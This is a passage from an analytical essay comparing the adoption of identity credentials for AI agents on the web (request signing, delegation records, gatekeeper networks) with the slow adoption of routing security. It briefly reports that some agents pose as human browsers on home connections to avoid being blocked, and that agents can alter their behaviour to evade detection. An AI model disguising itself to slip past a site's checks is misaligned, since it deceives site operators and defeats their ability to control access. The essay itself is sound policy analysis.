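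So far, governments have mostly issued advice and made plans for their own systems. In the United States, NIST has run a wider initiative on standards for AI agents since February 2026, in addition to its non-binding work on agent identity.

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, called for a common identity system that would include AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate. Cossa was concerned that security policy had been moving towards giving each user and device as little access as possible, while an agent needs broad access to work independently. The government had no single system for establishing an agent's identity across its agencies. His office planned to start testing tools that autumn, but these were for the government's own use, so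 they would not help a hotel recognise a travel company's agent.

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the rules in five jurisdictions as of April 2026. None of the binding rules they list requires an agent to prove its operator's identity to another company's service.

| Jurisdiction | Main measures | Connection to agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act transparency duties, due from August 2026; digital identity wallets | People must know when they are dealing with AI; wallets identify citizens, not agents |
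| United States | NIST's concept paper and standards initiative | Voluntary; no federal law on AI identity |
| China | Labels for AI-generated content, since September 2025; draft rules on virtual humans | Labels apply to content; the draft would forbid using virtual humans to get around identity checks |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act and business guidelines | No binding obligations |
| Singapore | Governance framework for agents and a security supplement | Guidance that covers identity spoofing |

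The EU's wallets could still help with part of the problem by letting customers prove who they are before giving an agent permission. But Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a framework for deciding who is liable when an agent acts outside its instructions. Companies therefore have less reason to keep proof of who authorized what than if they could lose a lawsuit without it.

### Will a few companies decide which agents get in?

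The main objection to credentials checked by intermediaries is that they could give a few companies control over who may run an agent. Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the popular sites that Chen and colleagues studied, but accounted for 75% of the refusals. If both companies refused to recognise a new operator's signature, its agent could lose access to a large part of the web, even if few site owners had considered whether to block it. A small operator would have little bargaining power and might not know whom to ask for recognition.

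The *DRAFT Charter* of the WebBotAuthN Working Group, the IETF group working on Web Bot Auth, calls for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and sites. It also rules out "any new 'choke points'" around the identity of automated clients. The protocol reflects that aim, since an operator can start signing without registering with anyone.

Chen and colleagues argue that signatures would help small operators, since the current system favours companies that own addresses. A key is much cheaper than a block of addresses, but a new operator still has to earn a reputation before others will accept its credential. If most popular sites rely on the same few networks, those are the networks it has to convince.

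The draft charter also excludes sharing bots' reputations from the group's work. This avoids creating an official blacklist, but a new operator has no standard way to take a good record from one network to another. Meunier and Major expect some sites to get keys from lists compiled by others, and a separate proposal from June 2026 describes a registry format for agents. If several lists competed, an operator rejected by one could apply to another, but a single dominant list would become another choke point.

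The charter's promise covers only new choke points, so the group could keep it without weakening existing ones. Small operators have better access to less popular sites for now, since only about one in ten of those sites refused the user agents when they offered no proof.

The group is also behind schedule. Its draft charter called for sending the main specification to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards, in April 2026. On 1 September the group had still not sent the specification, which remained a working draft. A guide to running the system was due in August and was supposed to address the system's effects on the openness of the web.

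## Which lessons from routing carry over to agents?

Each lesson from routing depends on some feature of networks, so it should apply to agents only if they share that feature. Routing and agents differ in several relevant ways.

| Feature | Networks | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the credential vouches for | Address blocks, which are scarce and come from a registry | A web address, which is cheap and easy to replace |
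| Who has to make changes | Tens of thousands of separate networks | Each operator, which can update all the agents it hosts at once |
| What the signer gains | Protection, where other networks check | Access, where sites refuse agents that can't prove their names |
| What a party without a credential looks like | A network that hasn't signed | Possibly a person using a browser |
| What the credential has to express | Which network may originate a prefix | What the agent may do, for whom and on what terms |

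### Signing and checking wait for each other

RPKI stalled at first because a ROA protected its holder only at networks that checked routes against ROAs, and checking helped only with routes that had one. Agent signatures have the same weakness. Browserbase, a company that runs remote browsers for agents, compares its signature to a passport and says its usefulness depends on how many parties accept it.

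But the first agent operators to sign have more to gain than the first address holders did. Networks accepted unsigned routes, so signing didn't give address holders any access they lacked. Websites already turn away many agents that can't prove their identity, so signing could get agents into sites that accept a signature as proof.

A signed request also needs only two willing parties. A travel company and a hotel can benefit on the first day even if nobody else takes part. Gill and colleagues noted that secure routing did not fit the usual models of how technologies spread. In those models, people look only at whether their immediate neighbours have adopted something, but the value of path validation depends on how many whole paths are secure. Signed requests fit the models better. In The ISP Column, Huston lists dependence on coordination across the entire internet among the common causes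 of failure, and agent signatures avoid that dependence.

Agent operators can also move faster than address holders could. Address holders had to recover lost passwords and work out which customers were using their addresses, while a company that hosts its own agent can change its software once and sign for every user. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta started signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it, though few were signed by the end of the month. About three weeks before the signing started, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, and it had complained that the agent did not identify itself. The timing doesn't prove that Meta was responding to Amazon's complaint.

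The main obstacle to request signing is that agents can access websites without it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only one of the 30 agents it covered, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, signed its requests. Six used browser-like names and home or local internet connections, which made them look like human visitors. Networks that didn't want to sign their routes had little need for a disguise like this, and none was available to them.

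If the large content delivery networks let signed agents into sites that refuse unsigned ones, most big operators of hosted agents will probably be signing most of their requests by the end of 2028. Researchers could check this by sending each agent to a server they run, as Chen and colleagues did with Anthropic's page fetcher.

### A few gatekeepers can end the wait

A few large carriers could protect thousands of other networks because so much traffic crosses them. The web that agents visit is similarly concentrated, since Cloudflare and Akamai can check signatures for about half of popular sites.

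These companies also have a commercial motive that carriers lacked. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare added signatures to its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, the same day it began testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. Cloudflare can't bill for a crawler unless it knows who runs it. The card networks Visa and Mastercard also moved early, working with Cloudflare in October 2025 on payment schemes that use the same kind of signature.

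Carriers gave address holders only an indirect reason to sign, since they never refused unsigned routes. Under the draft by Meunier and Major, a website can give agent operators a more direct reason by refusing an unsigned request and asking for a signature. A content delivery network that refused unsigned requests from every agent giving a known name would be acting more like Gmail, which refused unauthenticated bulk mail, than like a carrier such as AT&T.

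Routing also relied on registries to get address holders to sign. Agents have no registry, but cloud platforms can do a similar job. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, where other companies run their agents, signs those agents' browser traffic. It currently uses one key for the whole service, although Amazon plans separate keys for customers. A site that blocked this key because one customer's agent behaved badly would also block every other customer's agents. China's registry could sign for hundreds of networks without this problem because each ROA still named the network it authorized.

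If Cloudflare, or a company with similar reach, required a signature from every agent that gave a known name, most such traffic on its network should be signed within a year. If most of it remained unsigned, the company would have had less power than the history of routing suggests. The same would be true if the named traffic largely disappeared, because that would mean operators had disguised their agents rather than sign.

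### Unsigned traffic stays welcome for years

Networks still accept unsigned routes because too many legitimate ones have no ROA. Websites are even less able to refuse unsigned requests, because people's browsers don't sign the requests they send.

Meunier and Major advise sites to sort requests that carry a signature into verified, invalid and unverified, which resemble the routing categories valid, invalid and "not found". But networks can also use a ROA to detect impostors that have signed nothing, whereas under the draft a site can conclude nothing from a missing signature, even if the request uses the name of an operator that normally signs. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, so a site that refused the unsigned ones would sometimes refuse the real agent. Google advises sites to rely mainly on address checks and to treat signatures as an extra.

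Refusing unsigned agents also encourages them to stop calling themselves agents. Sites can sometimes still detect them, so South (2025) is too pessimistic in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation that calls it nearly impossible to tell the actions of an agent that controls a browser from those of its user. Chen and colleagues found that about a tenth of sites refused a simple program that called itself Chrome, presumably because it didn't behave like a full browser. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a system that identifies agents by several layers of technical and behavioural traces, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) cites other work of this kind. But agents can change their behaviour to avoid detection, whereas a hijacker can't alter a ROA.

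The growth of agent traffic should make refusal even harder. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a position paper by Cloudflare's Bryan Becker. Becker points out that a site could once block proxies and other intermediaries and ask users to switch them off, but that this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". Cloudflare has an interest in this conclusion because it sells services that would help sites admit agents selectively. Still, a hotel that turned away most of its visitors would clearly lose bookings.

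Browser makers could get credentials adopted faster than anyone could in routing. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reports that they are working with Cloudflare on a protocol to verify legitimate traffic from both people and agents. A few companies control the most widely used browsers and update them automatically, so most people could have a credential within months of a decision to issue one. Sites could then refuse visitors without one and still serve most people. This would hurt people who use unusual browsers or want to stay anonymous. At an IETF meeting in November 2025, security engineer Eric Rescorla defended anonymous browsing and said he didn't want to kill it, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025).

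If the main browsers don't include such a credential, most popular sites will probably still accept unsigned requests for their ordinary public pages at the end of 2030. This prediction would be wrong if Cloudflare or Akamai started refusing those requests by default anyway.

### Adopters fear whoever controls the credentials

Some operators objected to RPKI because a network can get a certificate only from the registry or supplier that allocated its addresses. Addresses are scarce, so an operator in a dispute with its registry can't easily get replacements.

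An agent operator faces no such monopoly. But a new credential is almost worthless because new domains are so easy to get. A ROA from a network founded yesterday is as good as one from AT&T, because the registry has confirmed who holds the addresses. An agent operator has to earn a good record before its credential is worth much, and good records are scarce.

The companies that check signatures and keep those records therefore hold the power over agents. An operator must register its keys with Cloudflare for its bot to count as verified there. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a separate category for agents that act for individual users. These agents must sign their requests and comply with Cloudflare's policy.

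This worried many engineers at the November 2025 meeting. Mark Nottingham, who has written about uses for bot authentication, saw a risk that bots would become concentrated in a few companies as reputations built up. Daniel Gillmor feared that the system would become a fast lane for well-resourced providers. For example, he said, a consumer group might want to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see, but if its bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. The chairs acknowledged that many in the room disagreed with the group's charter. In that charter, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group promises care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks" but sets no test for whether it has succeeded.

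The digital rights group EFF defends automated access because journalists, archivists and price-comparison services depend on it. Its article, also published on Techdirt as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, warns that signatures would help sites block "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn't paid". Sites can already block anyone they like, as Amazon did with Muse, but signatures would make a list of approved bots much easier to enforce.

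Critics of agent signatures can build an alternative, whereas network operators who distrusted the routing registries could refuse to sign but couldn't set up another registry for the same addresses. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a site recognise wanted traffic and limit its volume without tying a request to a particular sender. It would remove much of the power that comes from tracking reputations, though someone would still have to decide who gets the anonymous credential. Payments also have rival designs. KYAPay, an alternative to AP2, combines verified identity and payment details in one token so that an agent can use a service it has never dealt with.

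Fear of control will therefore probably lead to competing credentials more than to outright refusal. If access to popular sites still depends on lists that individual companies maintain, agent operators will probably still need at least two incompatible credentials to reach most large sites and payment services at the end of 2028. This prediction would be wrong if all the main content delivery and card networks accepted a single registration by then.

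### The simple proof spreads long before the richer one

Origin validation spread while path validation did not, largely because BGPsec, the path validation protocol, needs every network on the path to take part. An operator's signature on a request is like a route origin authorization (ROA), because the recipient can check it without help from anyone else. But if a delegation record has to pass between different companies' agents, any company that can't pass it on breaks the chain, as in BGPsec.

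Permission is also much harder to write down than the origin of a prefix. A computer checks whether an announcement stays within a ROA's maximum length by comparing two numbers. Suppose a customer lets the travel assistant "arrange a trip", and the assistant lets a specialist "make refundable bookings". The hotel's software would have to determine whether the second permission fits inside the first, and whether either covers a cancellation fee. Otsuka and colleagues report that services have no shared vocabulary for such comparisons and that no production-ready standard carries a verifiable chain across several agents.

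South argues that existing tools work well inside a single company, because one administrator sets the terms and runs the login system. Problems arise when agents cross company boundaries. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions before passing a token on, without contacting the company that issued it. But if the customer then cancels the trip, no immediate signal reaches every agent that holds a copy. South suggests capping the number of times an agent can use a token, to limit the damage before the cancellation reaches every agent.

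The longer a chain of organisations is, the less likely it is to be fully covered by compatible credentials. Suppose a share p of organisations can issue, pass on and check these credentials, and that each organisation participates independently of the others. The probability that a chain of n organisations is fully covered is then pⁿ. The Lisbon booking involves four organisations: the travel company, the specialist, the hotel chain and the payment processor.

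| Organisations taking part | Two-party exchanges covered | Four-party chains covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 96% | 92% | 85% |

At 85% participation, nearly three-quarters of two-party exchanges are covered, but only about half of four-party chains. Covering 85% of four-party chains would require 96% participation. The relative gap is wider early on, when a company is deciding whether to invest. At 50% participation, a two-party exchange is four times as likely to be covered as a four-party chain.

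Rival credentials would make this worse. If half the participants used one system and half used another, with no way to translate between them, all four members of a chain would use the same system only one time in eight. At 85% participation, coverage would fall from 52% to less than 7%.

In practice, participation would not be independent, because large firms would probably adopt first and often deal with each other. Suppose half of all chains involve only large firms, which all take part, and the other half involve only small firms, 70% of which take part. Average participation is still 85%, but coverage of four-party chains rises to 62%. Coverage also rises if one company fills two places in the chain. If the travel company ran the specialist agent itself, only three organisations would have to take part, and coverage would be 61% even with independent participation at 85%.

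Clustering can also lower coverage. Suppose three of the four places in each chain always went to large firms that took part, and the fourth to a small hotel with a 40% chance of taking part. Average participation would again be 85%, but only 40% of chains would be covered, because each chain would need its hotel to take part. Large firms could therefore make secure travel booking common between major brands long before it worked for a family-run guesthouse.

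Some richer proofs avoid most of this arithmetic. An AP2 mandate remains verifiable no matter how many agents pass it on, and ASPA has a similar advantage over BGPsec. Payments also involve a group of companies with money at stake in every dispute, which path validation never had.

Sites may also accept partial solutions. Cloudflare now gives its customers a scrambled user identifier, so that a site can block one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. The identifier doesn't show what the user permitted the agent to do. In the paper that argued against blocking agents, Becker also announced a coalition to take delegation work to standards bodies, though Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members.

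If companies keep using several formats for permissions, most large operators should be signing their requests well before most tasks passed between unrelated companies carry a delegation record that the last company can verify. Payment mandates may spread sooner, but they shouldn't count as delegation records because they cover only the purchase. The prediction would be wrong if verifiable delegation between companies without a prior contract became normal before request signing did, or at about the same time.

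### Does the comparison with routing mislead?

The best argument against the comparison is that knowing the sender helps far more in deciding whether to accept a route announcement than in deciding whether to let an agent use a site. If a network has the right to originate a prefix, its announcement is usually fine. But a hotel can know which company runs an agent without knowing whether the agent will book a room, copy every price on the site or follow instructions that an attacker hid on a web page.

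Alissa Cooper asked at the November 2025 meeting whether sites cared about a bot's identity or were using it as a stand-in for behaviour, though it seemed a poor one. Cloudflare similarly writes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". An agent's signature doesn't even prove that an AI model is involved, since, as *Proof-of-Agentness* notes, an ordinary script can use an agent's identity.

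John Levine thought that email spam was a closer comparison than routing. Anyone can register a domain and send authenticated mail from it, so mailbox providers have spent three decades learning to judge senders by their behaviour. On this view, signatures could spread to nearly every agent within a few years and still leave sites with most of their present problems. RPKI's slow adoption would then help predict how soon agents will use signatures, but not how much signatures will help sites.

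The parties' interests are also more closely aligned in routing, where almost everyone wants traffic to reach its rightful destination and most invalid routes are mistakes. Users, agents and sites sometimes have conflicting interests, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, although a 2025 presentation to the IETF on Google's reCAPTCHA claimed that their incentives were aligned because all of them want users to get what they came for. An agent operator that is blocked after signing can stop signing the next day, so adoption could reverse more easily than it has with ROAs.

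Unlike routing security, signature checks for agents were deployed before they were standardized. Engineers spent 15 years designing routing security before operators had a finished standard. Rijo's account of Web Bot Auth shows that Cloudflare was checking agents' signatures in production more than a year before the IETF group adopted its first document. Routing's 28-year timeline doesn't indicate how long adoption will take for agents.

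These objections are convincing on speed and on the value of a signature. They weaken the two structural lessons less, and email supports both. Mailbox providers accepted unauthenticated mail for decades, and forwarded mail can still fail an authentication check that it would pass if sent directly. A chain of agents faces the same problem whether or not the people at either end are honest.

Sites could test whether email or routing is the better comparison by recording abuse separately for signed and unsigned agents. If signed agents caused about as much abuse per request as unsigned ones, sites would have to judge agents mainly by behaviour, as mailbox providers do with senders. If signed agents caused much less, and the difference lasted after dishonest operators learned to sign, sites could rely more on identity, as networks do in routing.
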